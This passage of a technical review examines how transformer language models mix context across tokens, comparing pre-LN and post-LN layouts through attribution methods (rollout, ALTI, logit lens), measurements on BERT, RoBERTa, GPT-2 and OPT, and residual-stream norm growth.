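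A term's size doesn't necessarily show how useful it is. Mickus and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover masked words from one term at a time. Accuracy was 15% with the input term, 49% with the attention term and 54% with the feed-forward term, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". In telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, the attention term alone (66.7%) did slightly better than the complete vector (66.0%) and better than the larger feed-forward term (64.6%). The dot product therefore describes what the output vector consists of, but showing how useful each term is to the model requires other evidence.

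### Dependence on the newest update

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, arrived at a similar contrast while asking why post-LN models are hard to train. They scale every sublayer output to variance one, call the result $\hat a_j$, and write the normalized stream after sublayer $i$ as

$$\hat x_i = \sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,\hat a_j .$$

The weight $w_{ii}$ measures how strongly the stream depends on its latest update. If all updates have equal variance, $w_{ii}^2$ is $1/i$ in a pre-LN network and constant in a post-LN network. This repeats the equal-size calculation, with the input counted as one of the updates.

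They also measured the weights in 6-layer English-to-German translation models with both layouts. At initialization, the pre-LN model depended about equally on all previous updates, consistent with the calculation. Each of its layers grew more dependent on its own updates during training, but even the final model depended on them less than the post-LN model did. Both models were trained on the same task and dataset, so differences in pretraining, which complicate any comparison of BERT with GPT-2, cannot explain this result.

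According to Liu and colleagues, this dependence also makes post-LN training unstable. Under their assumptions, a small random change to all the weights changes the output by an amount proportional to $\sum_i w_{ii}^2$. This sum grows in proportion to the number of layers $N$ in post-LN but only as $\log N$ in pre-LN. When they randomly perturbed untrained networks, the output changes followed both curves closely ($R^2 = 0.99$). The fit was weaker for real optimizer steps ($R^2 = 0.75$), though the post-LN output still changed more, by several orders of magnitude. An initialization that keeps the dependence low early in training let them train a 72-layer post-LN model, which supports their explanation.

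Low dependence seems to hurt performance. In a search over 15 training settings, the pre-LN model converged in all of them and the post-LN model in only 8, but the post-LN model did better in 7 of those 8. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a late pre-LN layer changes the stream so little that adding another one resembles widening the layer before it. If they are right, small relative updates in late pre-LN layers reflect something about the computation, not only an artifact of units.

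### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The post-LN formula has a recent use in the logit lens, a technique for finding what a network would predict if it stopped at layer $k$. In a pre-LN model, the logit lens takes the stream after layer $k$, applies the final LN and multiplies by the output matrix, which is equivalent to setting all later updates to zero. In a post-LN model, the same shortcut would skip the later LNs, whose gains the output layer was trained with.

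Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extended the technique to the 15-layer post-LN network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They set the updates of all layers after $k$ to zero but keep the later LNs, with their gains and without their biases. They justify this with the decomposition of Mickus and colleagues, in which every remaining term is multiplied by the gains of all later LNs. They recompute the means and standard deviations from the truncated vector. Apart from its effect through the means, this choice changes only the length of the result, since each $\sigma$ divides the whole vector by a single number.

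Leela's network also multiplies the residual by 2.34 before each addition, a method called DeepNorm that makes deep post-LN models easier to train. In the formula, each term is multiplied by this factor once for every LN it passes through after its own. In the equal-size case, this raises the input's share after 30 sublayers from about one part in a billion to 0.65%.

To test whether the intermediate predictions were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the versions of the network play against one another. Playing strength rose with every layer, from 351 Elo points for the input alone to 609 after the first layer, 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network. The last layer brought the largest gain. This is consistent with a layout that favors late updates, but also with a network that does its most valuable work last for other reasons, and no pre-LN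 version of Leela exists for comparison.

In many chess puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but the full network's output was a different move. In a set of puzzles selected for this pattern, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer in 63% of cases and lost that rank only in the last feed-forward sublayer. The result does not appear to depend on the treatment of the biases, since keeping them changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

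### From layers back to input tokens

The formulas so far trace a contribution to the sublayer that wrote it. Context mixing concerns the tokens it came from, and after the first layer these are no longer easy to identify, because the vector at each position is already a mixture. Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, estimates the mixture by multiplying matrices. Let $A^l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, with one row per receiving token, and $I$ the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Then

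$$\hat A^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^l = \hat A^l\,\hat A^{l-1}\cdots\hat A^1 ,$$

and row $i$ of $R^l$ estimates how much each input token contributes to token $i$ after layer $l$.

Take two tokens and two identical layers, in which the first token gives 80% of its attention to the second and the second gives 60% to the first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.6 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

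After two layers, the share of the second token in the first is $0.6\times0.4 + 0.4\times0.7 = 52\%$.

The factor of 0.5 is an assumption, which Ferrando and colleagues called a drawback in 2022. With weights of 0.2 for attention and 0.8 for the residual, which are closer to the ratios measured for BERT, the share falls from 52% to 28%. Equal weights also imply that the direct residual path halves in every layer, as in the equal-size post-LN case. This would exaggerate context mixing even more for a pre-LN model with a long residual stream.

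Later methods replace $\hat A^l$ with a matrix $C^l$ of measured contributions, which include the residual. ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, fills $C^l$ with their distance-based scores, and a method by Modarressi and colleagues from the same year uses norms. In 2023 Ferrando and colleagues combined ALTI with the logit formula. If the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit, and a given input token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the combined method credits the token with $10\times\tfrac12 + 4\times\tfrac14 = 6$. It keeps the actual sizes of the logit updates and uses proportions only for the mixing that came before them.

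ALTI divides each row of $C^l$ by its sum, which discards the layer's scale. Suppose that in one layer a token's own part has length 30 and its context part has length 10. The feed-forward sublayer then lengthens the stream, and in the next layer the two parts have lengths 300 and 100. Both rows become $(0.75, 0.25)$, although the second layer added ten times as much context as the first. Rollout gives the first layer's context a share of $0.25\times0.75 \approx 19\%$ in the result. If we assume for simplicity that the lengths add, the context vector that the first layer added makes up only 10 parts in 400, or 2.5%.

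The higher figure is right only if the feed-forward sublayer's output contains the tokens in the same proportions as its input, an assumption built into the row-normalized matrices. In a post-LN network, the missing information is in the standard deviation of the feed-forward sublayer's LN, which also cancels when each row is divided by its sum. Rollout therefore makes the layouts look more alike than they are, because it keeps the balance between context and residual within each attention block but discards the growth of the residual stream from one block to the next.

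## Context mixing measured in trained encoders and decoders

The most thorough measurements of the balance between context and residual come from BERT and its relatives. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) computed the context-mixing ratio in 32 masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. All are post-LN. They include BERT in sizes from 2 to 24 layers, 25 versions of BERT-base with different random seeds, and RoBERTa in two sizes.

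### Five ratios for the same attention blocks

The paper computes the ratio in five ways, which differ in how much of the attention block they include. The table gives the means over all tokens and layers for the Wikipedia sequences.

| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by norm | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a residual of assumed equal size | 48.6% | 47.9% |
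| Attention and residual, by norm | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, residual and LN, by norm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In BERT-base, a token's attention weight on itself is 2.9%, but its own share of the attention output is 14.8% by norm. One likely reason is that the vectors from many other tokens partly cancel when the layer adds them.

The third row follows the assumption behind the original rollout method, so its values are half those in the first row and can never exceed 50%. The actual residual vector is much longer than this assumption implies, and including it lowers the average ratio from 85.2% to 22.3%. LN lowers it by another 3.5 points, so the residual connection accounts for nearly all of the drop. For individual tokens in BERT-base, the full calculation gives ratios from 1.3% to 61.3%.

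BERT-base's mean norm-based ratio barely depends on the text. The full calculation gives 18.5% on film reviews, 18.3% on sentence pairs from ten genres and 18.6% on news sentences. These inputs average 21 to 39 tokens, compared with 122 for the Wikipedia sequences. The share of attention weight on other tokens does change with length, falling to 91.7% for the news sentences, the shortest of the four sets. Because the norm-based ratio stays nearly constant, input length is unlikely to explain differences between post-LN encoders.

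The random seed used in training also has little effect. The 25 versions of BERT-base trained with different seeds average 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The original BERT-base is about three standard deviations above that average, which suggests that its training differed in more than the seed.

### Why attention adds so little

If attention's output were as long as the residual, the ratio would be close to 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the much lower values to attention shrinking its output. The value and output matrices shorten the vectors they transform, and attention places much of its weight on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. The LN's gain then shortens the attention part further relative to the residual.

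Comparing the models of different sizes gives a rough test of this explanation. The next table shows the stretch factor, which is the earlier estimate of the factor by which the value and output matrices change the length of a random vector, averaged over layers.

| Model | Layers | Stretch factor | Ratio before LN | Ratio after LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 27.2% | 26.4% |
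| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 19.1% | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.8% | 19.7% |

The six BERT models rank in the same order by stretch factor and by ratio before LN, as the explanation predicts, but RoBERTa-base does not fit. Its matrices lengthen a random vector in every layer, by 30% on average, but its ratio before LN is about the same as that of RoBERTa-large, whose matrices shorten random vectors. A low ratio therefore does not require matrices that shrink vectors. In RoBERTa-base, attention may put more of its weight on short vectors, the vectors it adds may cancel each other more, or real token vectors may point in directions that the matrices stretch less than random ones.

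The effect of LN has the same sign in all eight models, but its size varies with the learned gain, from 0.1 points in RoBERTa-large to 4.2 in BERT-large.

Larger BERT models mix less per layer but may still mix more overall because they have more layers. A crude estimate assumes that every layer replaces the same share of a token's vector with context, equal to the model's mean mixing ratio. Under this assumption, the share that has never passed through another token is about 39% after the two layers of BERT-tiny, 8% after the 12 layers of BERT-base and 2% after the 24 layers of BERT-large. The estimate leaves out the feed-forward sublayers and treats norm ratios as shares, but it shows that a ratio of 15% per layer is compatible with thorough mixing in a deep model. The decrease in per-layer mixing with size may be particular to BERT, because RoBERTa-large has a higher ratio than RoBERTa-base.

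The low ratio may explain why several studies around 2019 found almost no loss of accuracy when they removed the learned attention patterns of many heads or replaced them with uniform ones. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the patterns mattered little because the residual connection and LN suppress most of what attention adds. This is plausible, but a head with a uniform pattern still supplies an average of the context, and redundancy among heads would produce the same finding.

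### Differences between layers and between tokens

Later layers tend to mix context less than earlier ones. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its mean ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. Because LN resets the residual before each sublayer, an accumulating residual stream can't cause this decline. A similar decline in a pre-LN model would therefore not be enough to show that the growing norm is responsible, since it could come partly from whatever makes late layers of BERT and RoBERTa add less context.

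The ratio also depends on the model's task at each position. In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, it is 19 to 30% for masked tokens and 15 to 20% for all tokens together. The model has to predict a masked word from its context, but at most other positions the correct output is the word already there. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that BERT behaves like an autoencoder there, reproducing its input, so it should be expected to preserve more than it mixes.

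Common words in BERT-base take in more context than rare ones. The rank correlation between the ratio and a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) is −0.84 before LN and −0.54 after it. In the 25 versions with different seeds, the averages are −0.79 and −0.36. The gain thus changes which tokens seem to mix most, although it moves the mean by only a few points. In a pre-LN model, comparisons between tokens could depend heavily on whether one includes the next LN. The link with frequency also appears in BERT-large, but in the two smallest models the correlation is positive both before and after LN.

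### Measuring distance instead of length

All these percentages are based on the assumption that a longer vector contributes more. Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to this assumption, one about direction and one about outlier coordinates, so in 2022 they proposed ALTI, a distance-based method that doesn't rely on it.

The Euclidean version of the score treats short vectors more harshly than a norm does. Let the vectors in the sum be at right angles to one another, and let one short vector have length $t$ in an output of length $\|y\|$. Its score is then approximately

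$$\|y\| - \sqrt{\|y\|^2 - t^2} \approx \frac{t^2}{2\|y\|},$$

so a vector half as long receives a quarter of the score. This explains why the longer pre-LN residual in the earlier numerical example reduced the distance-based share so much more than the norm ratio.

Ferrando and colleagues tested which score better identifies the words a model relies on. They used versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, or to predict whether a masked verb is singular or plural. They ranked the words of each input by importance using each attribution method, deleted the top 5, 10, 20 or 50%, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average drop, called comprehensiveness, should be large if the ranking is right. They also kept only the top words and deleted the rest. The average drop in that case,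 called sufficiency, should be small.

The table below compares rollout with three kinds of scores and with integrated gradients on BERT. Integrated gradients is a standard method that adds up the gradient of the output as the input moves in steps from a blank baseline to its actual value. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Verb number |
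|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| Rollout of norms | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.148 / 0.115 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI, Euclidean distance | 0.300 / 0.045 | 0.286 / 0.031 | 0.374 / 0.088 |
| ALTI, sum of absolute differences | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

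Norms improve on attention weights in every column, and distances improve on norms by a wide margin. Averaged across all models and datasets, ALTI is 58% better than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness and 38% better on sufficiency. Most of the gain over norms comes from using the distance to the output. Using absolute rather than squared differences matters little in BERT but more in RoBERTa, where it raises comprehensiveness on the long reviews from 0.203 to 0.266. These results strongly support the objection about direction, while the effect of outlier coordinates seems to vary between models.

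ALTI also ranked words more consistently across models than gradient methods did. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by training ten versions of BERT with different seeds on the short reviews and comparing the 25% of words that each method ranked highest.

These tests measure how well a score ranks words, so they don't establish whether 19% of a token's new vector in BERT-base comes from context, or some smaller share. A score that understated the context share by the same factor everywhere could still rank the words correctly. Deleting words also creates broken sentences unlike anything in training, which adds noise to the probabilities. The results are still a good reason to prefer distances when tracing which words a post-LN encoder uses.

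### Extending the measurement to GPT-2 and OPT

The 2021 calculation covers only the attention block of post-LN encoders. In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues extended it to whole layers and applied it to 11 post-LN encoders and two pre-LN decoders, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million).

The obstacle is the nonlinear function $g$ in the feed-forward sublayer. They divide its output among the source tokens with integrated gradients, starting from zero. If the tokens contribute $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to one coordinate before $g$, and $S$ is their sum, the rule reduces to

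$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = z_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}.$$

BERT uses $\text{GELU}(S) = S\,\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and lies between 0 and 1, so token $j$'s share of the output is $z_j\Phi(S)$. For example, contributions of 3 and −1 add up to 2. Since $\Phi(2)$ is 0.98, the two tokens' shares are 2.93 and −0.98, which sum exactly to the output of 1.95. As with LN, the shares add up exactly only if a factor is held fixed, in this case $\Phi(S)$, which would change if a token were removed because $S$ would change.

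The results probably do not depend on this choice. On BERT-tiny, the experimenters got similar results with Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could enter the sum.

The main measure is again one minus the rank correlation between the maps of contributions before and after a component.

| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward sublayer | 0.21 | 0.15 |
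| Feed-forward sublayer, without the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| LN | 0.27 | 0.38 |

On average, the feed-forward sublayer changes the map by similar amounts in BERT-base and GPT-2, but at different depths. The largest changes are in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT-base, and in the early layers of GPT-2. In the other models too, the changes are larger in the middle and late layers of the encoders and in the early layers of the decoders. Some of the changes make linguistic sense. For example, in "She loves math rather than engaging in", the third feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 strengthens the contribution of "rather" to "than".

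Kobayashi and colleagues identify the effect of the residual connection as the other main difference between BERT and GPT-2. They plot it layer by layer but give no average and leave its cause to future work. A comparison of vector lengths is more informative. In most layers of both models, the vector that the residual connection carries past the feed-forward sublayer is more than twice as long as the sublayer's output. The residual is less dominant in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. The GPT-2 result fits the growth of the residual vector in a pre-LN model, where it is still short in early layers. But the layers with a less dominant residual, in both models, also show the largest feed-forward effects, so the pattern could equally reflect where the feed-forward sublayers contribute most to context mixing.

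The second row of the table bears more directly on placement. Both models have 768 coordinates, so 1% means about eight of them. Without these few coordinates, the measured effect of the feed-forward sublayer in GPT-2 almost disappears. The sublayer writes very large values into a few coordinates, but the next LN shrinks them with small gains, so the net change in the map after the residual and that LN is small. In a post-LN model, the gain has already reduced these outliers in the layer's output, whereas in a pre-LN model they remain at full size in the raw residual stream. Euclidean norms of that stream can therefore depend heavily on coordinates that LN shrinks before the next sublayer receives them.

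The study shows that LN and the feed-forward sublayer rearrange contributions in both layouts. It doesn't establish whether GPT-2 mixes less context than BERT, because none of these figures is a context-mixing ratio, and a component can change either the order of contributions or the total from context without changing the other.

### Tracing the predictions of decoders to earlier words

For decoders, Ferrando and colleagues tested two versions of their 2023 logit method. The simpler version, Logit, assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word at that position, while ALTI-Logit corrects for mixing in earlier layers. Comparing the two indicates whether the estimate of context mixing helps.

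The tests are sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In the earlier example "A report about the Impressionists has", that word is "report". Each method ranks the earlier words by how much they favor the correct continuation over the incorrect one. The score is 1 if the relevant word comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives averages over nine sets from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, over four sets with longer distances between subject and verb, and over one set that requires the correct name, as in the earlier example with Lee and Evelyn. "Erasure" means deleting a word and recording the effect, and "gradient" means the length of the gradient for each word.

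| Model and test | Random order | Erasure | Gradient | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, BLiMP | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Small, distant subject and verb | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 Small, correct name | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, BLiMP | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL, distant subject and verb | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
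| GPT-2 XL, correct name | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction for mixing helps most when the relevant word is far away. In the set with the greatest distance, 16 tokens on average, it raises the score from 0.45 to 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and from 0.42 to 0.63 in GPT-2 XL. This makes sense because information from a distant subject can pass through more positions before it reaches the verb. Ferrando and colleagues report the same advantage on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Large, the 125-million-parameter OPT, and the 560-million and 1.1-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, a multilingual decoder.

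The correction can lower scores at short distances. When a noun has to agree with a determiner two tokens earlier, as in "that unlucky person", plain Logit scores 0.95 in GPT-2 Small and ALTI-Logit scores 0.81. The gap is wider in GPT-2 XL, where they score 0.93 and 0.62. On sentences such as "Even Danielle also leaves", where "ever" would be wrong in place of "also", Logit and ALTI-Logit both do worse than a random order in GPT-2 Small, while the gradient does well. The estimates of mixing in these pre-LN models are therefore informative but not uniformly reliable. The benchmark is also limited, because a model may use words other than the one that grammar picks out.

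### Why BERT and GPT-2 do not isolate placement

Neither decoder study reports a mean context-mixing ratio for a pre-LN model, so neither has a figure that can be compared directly with BERT-base's 18.8%. The newest models they cover are OPT and BLOOM, from 2022, and they include no Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. One obstacle is the running time of whole-layer analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues found rises steeply with input length and model size. They expected the analysis to require heavy computation for models with billions of parameters.

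A ratio for GPT-2 would still not isolate the effect of layer normalization placement. BERT-base and GPT-2 Small are similar in size, but they differ in several other ways that could affect context mixing.

GPT-2 can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so its first token has no context and its second has only one other token. For long inputs, this restriction has little effect on the average attention weight given to other tokens. With uniform attention in a 122-token input, that average is 99.2% in BERT and 95.6% in GPT-2. The effect on norms could be larger, because the available vectors also differ.

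The training objective is probably more important. BERT mostly has to reproduce the word at each position, whereas GPT-2 has to predict the next word. Within a single post-LN model, masked tokens have mixing ratios as high as 30% in layers where the overall average is at most 20%, which shows how much the task can matter. The training objective could explain a difference of that size between BERT and GPT-2 without any effect from LN.

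The training data and procedure differ as well. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base are both 12-layer post-LN encoders that learn to fill in masked words, but RoBERTa trained on more text and without BERT's extra task of judging whether two passages belong together. Their mean ratios differ by 2.6 points, several times the spread between random seeds.

In the 2023 study, all 11 encoders are post-LN and both decoders are pre-LN, so any difference between the groups could come from the training objective, the direction of attention or the placement of LN. Adding more post-LN encoders and pre-LN decoders would not separate these influences. Separating them requires a pre-LN encoder or a post-LN decoder trained on the same text with the same objective as its counterpart.

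## Residual norm growth in pre-LN models

The residual stream of a pre-LN model usually gets longer from layer to layer, and every context-mixing ratio measured on the stream has this length in its denominator. How fast the stream grows depends on the size and the direction of the updates. When a sublayer adds an update $u$ to the stream $x$, the new squared norm is

$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u .$$

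The dot product $x\cdot u$ is positive if the update points partly along the stream, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the update cancels part of the stream.

### What the identity allows

Suppose all updates have the same length $a$ and are uncorrelated with the stream. Their dot products with the stream then average to zero, and each update adds $a^2$ to the squared norm. After $n$ updates the norm is $\sqrt{\|x_0\|^2 + na^2}$, which grows like the square root of depth. If the stream starts at length 1 and each update has length 1, the norm is 5 after 24 updates and reaches 10 only after 99. If the updates all pointed the same way as the stream, the norm would grow linearly, to 25 after 24 updates.

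Exponential growth requires updates that keep pace with the stream. If every update is $\rho$ times as long as the stream and forms the angle $\theta$ with it, each addition multiplies the norm by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2\rho\cos\theta + \rho^2}.$$

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report that the residual norm grows exponentially in instruction-tuned language models, and they derive this growth from the identity. They give the growth factor as $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ for an update that is "approximately aligned" with the stream, but that formula describes an update at right angles to the stream. An aligned update would give $1+\rho$. To produce growth of 4.5% per layer (the rate in GPT-2 XL, described below), an update at right angles must be about 30% as large as the stream, while an aligned update need only be 4.5% as large.

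| Angle between update and stream | Update length relative to stream | Resulting turn of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 0° |
| 60° | 8.5% | 4° |
| 90° | 30% | 17° |
| 120° | 108% | 64° |

To determine how much each layer changes the residual stream, we therefore need the length of its update, or the update's angle to the stream, as well as the stream's norm at each depth.

The additive connection alone does not explain exponential growth either. Each sublayer receives a normalized vector, so its updates do not automatically get longer as the residual stream grows. If later updates are longer, the difference must come from the learned weights.

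In a post-LN network, the LN after each addition resets the norm of the residual stream to $\sqrt d$, up to the gain and bias. Trained gains differ between layers and coordinates, so the norm can still vary with depth and, to some extent, with the direction of the vector, but these variations do not accumulate.

### Growth at initialization

Xiong and colleagues calculated the expected norms for both layouts in networks with randomly initialized weights. To simplify the calculation, they assumed Gaussian input vectors, square weight matrices and a single attention head that attends equally to all tokens.

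Random weights with mean zero make the expected dot product between stream and update zero, so only the squared norms remain in the identity. The feed-forward update has an expected squared norm of $d/2$, because the nonlinear function in their network, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. The attention update depends on how similar the tokens are. It comes from an average of $n$ normalized vectors, which has a squared norm of $d$ if they are all the same and of about $d/n$ if they are unrelated. Each layer therefore adds between $d/2$ and $3d/2$, and after $l$ layers

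$$\left(1+\tfrac{l}{2}\right)d \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x_l\|^2 \;\le\; \left(1+\tfrac{3l}{2}\right)d .$$

In this case, the residual norm of the pre-LN network grows with the square root of depth. In the post-LN network, the sum that enters the last LN of each layer has an expected squared norm of $3d/2$ at every depth, so it is about 22% longer than the normalized vector.

The growth also affects training. The derivative of LN is proportional to $\sqrt d/\|x\|$, so an LN whose input is ten times as long passes back a tenth of the gradient. In a pre-LN model with $L$ layers, the final LN therefore reduces the gradients by a factor of about $\sqrt L$. Xiong and colleagues measured the size of the gradient in the last feed-forward sublayer of untrained translation models with 6 to 14 layers in both encoder and decoder. It stayed at about 1.6 in the post-LN models and fell with depth in the pre-LN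 models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the length of a pre-LN stream as having almost no effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass.

### Growth in trained models

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual norm grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, and faster in the first few layers. The 4.5% figure comes from several dozen short texts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training data, and excludes the first token. At a constant 4.5% per layer, the norm would grow by a factor of 8.3 over 48 layers, the same factor as in the earlier numerical example, where it rises from 27.7 to 229.

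The table compares this rate with the bounds for untrained models. All values are multiples of the starting length $\sqrt d$.

| Layers | Untrained post-LN, before LN | Untrained pre-LN, lower bound | Untrained pre-LN, upper bound | Constant growth of 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 48 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

An eightfold increase over 48 layers is thus within the range for random weights, so we can infer little from the total about what training has done. The shape of the curve is more informative. Over the last 24 layers, a stream that grows by 4.5% per layer almost triples in length, whereas an untrained one grows by about 40%. Relative updates shrink with depth in an untrained model, but in GPT-2 XL they stay large enough to sustain a constant rate of growth for most of the network.

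Not all other models follow this pattern. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the norm grows faster than exponentially. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the residual stream rises from about 2 to almost 16 over 12 layers. The norm also grows throughout OPT models, but in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models it falls back in later layers. Norm growth is therefore a strong tendency in pre-LN models, but not a necessity.

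For newer models, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports norm growth over a limited range of layers. It also fits a linear model to the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next, with the log norm as one of the variables, and derives a second growth rate from that fit.

| Model | Growth over the range analyzed | Measured growth per layer | Growth per layer from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
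| GPT-2 Small | 4.3 times | 1.111 | 1.137 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 times | 1.077 | 1.107 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 4.4 times | 1.326 | 1.291 |

The two rates agree to within a few percent, which suggests that these streams regularly grow with depth. But the rates apply only to the layers analyzed, so compounding them over a whole network would be a mistake. Gemma 2's additional LN on each sublayer's output should limit the size of its updates, though that LN's learned gain can still make them larger.

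The norm grows partly because of the directions of the updates. In GPT-2 XL, uncorrelated updates of the observed sizes would produce much less growth than the model shows, so the updates must point partly along the existing stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found related evidence in sixteen decoders, including Qwen3.5, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They summarized in one number how quickly representations become dissimilar as the distance between layers increases, and compared it with the value that mutually perpendicular updates would give. The measured number was below that value in fifteen of the sixteen models. Neither the persistence of the initial embedding nor differences in update size explained the gap, which they attributed largely to correlated updates.

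The angle between a layer's contribution and the residual stream can also change within a model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) plots the cosine of this angle for each layer of Llama 3.1 70B and finds that it changes abruptly around the middle of the network. A growth formula with one fixed angle cannot describe all the layers of such a model.

### Why later updates are longer

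Updates could grow along with the residual stream in two ways. Later layers could have weights that produce longer outputs from inputs of the same length. Or something about the stream that LN preserves, such as the number of features in it, could make the sublayers respond more strongly. Features are directions in the stream that represent particular properties of the text. Two vectors can have the same length after LN while one activates more neurons than the other.

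The attention weights of GPT-2 XL support the first explanation. For each of the 25 heads in a layer, the norm of the combined value and output matrix $W_VW_O$ grows with depth at about the same rate as the norm of the actual attention output. The output bias is negligible until the last layers. However, only the growth rates match, because random input of standard length produces an attention output about five times as long as the real one. After about layer 30, the actual attention output also no longer grows as fast, and the feed-forward updates account for more of the residual norm's growth.

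When the feed-forward sublayers receive the same kind of random vector at each layer, their outputs grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. The growth there therefore comes from the weights rather than from properties of the stream, although the outputs are again longer than the real ones. The norms of the individual weight matrices grow much more slowly. In part of the network, the growth comes instead from the share of neurons with positive input, which rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20 for both random vectors and real streams. Random vectors are an imperfect substitute for real streams because they activate about four times as many neurons.

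These measurements count the LN gain as part of the weights that follow it, so a gain that rises with depth would have the same effect as larger matrices. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains change systematically with depth in 16 language models, and that about 99% of the gain dimensions follow a shared trajectory across layers. They interpret the growing norms as a sign that the network encodes each layer's depth, much as other mechanisms encode a token's position in the text. The regular gains fit this idea, but they would also arise if later layers required longer updates. Others regard the norm growth as a defect, the "curse of depth", because it weakens the contributions of deep layers.

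#### Outweighing instead of cancelling

The best-supported explanation for norm growth in GPT-2 XL seems to be that a sublayer can outweigh old information more easily than it can cancel it. Suppose one token's stream has length 30 and includes a component of length 3 that is no longer useful. Another token's stream points in the same direction but is twice as long, so its component has length 6. LN makes the two identical, so a sublayer that reads only the current token's vector writes the same update to both. An update of −3 along the component removes it from the first stream but leaves half of it in the second. If later layers instead write longer vectors, the old component shrinks relative to the rest of both streams, and this requires no information about the component's length.

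*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that normalizing a layer's input removes information about the residual stream's norm, which the layer would need in order to calibrate the effect of its output.

The falling norms in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models count against a strict version of this argument. The identity implies that the norm can fall only if $2\,x\cdot u$ is less than $-\|u\|^2$, so these models do cancel part of the stream. They may have learned to predict its length well enough to do this. The direction of the updates in GPT-2 XL also complicates the argument, because an update that points along the stream strengthens the information already there, which does not help new information outweigh it.

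Weight decay, which many training procedures use to penalize large weights, raises another difficulty. Weights that grow exponentially despite this penalty should bring a considerable benefit, and outweighing old features may or may not be enough. However, the penalty could be small because many implementations exempt the LN gains from weight decay, so the gains could grow while the penalized matrices stay small. The OPT models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and still show the growth.

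Vanishing gradients seem a possible but less likely explanation. In many systems that repeat a similar step, exponential change in the forward pass accompanies the opposite change in the backward gradients. However, pre-LN models largely avoid vanishing gradients because every layer's output has a direct path to the final LN, and a training failure would not obviously produce such regular growth. Forward growth and gradients may still be more loosely connected, though LN makes this hard to analyze.

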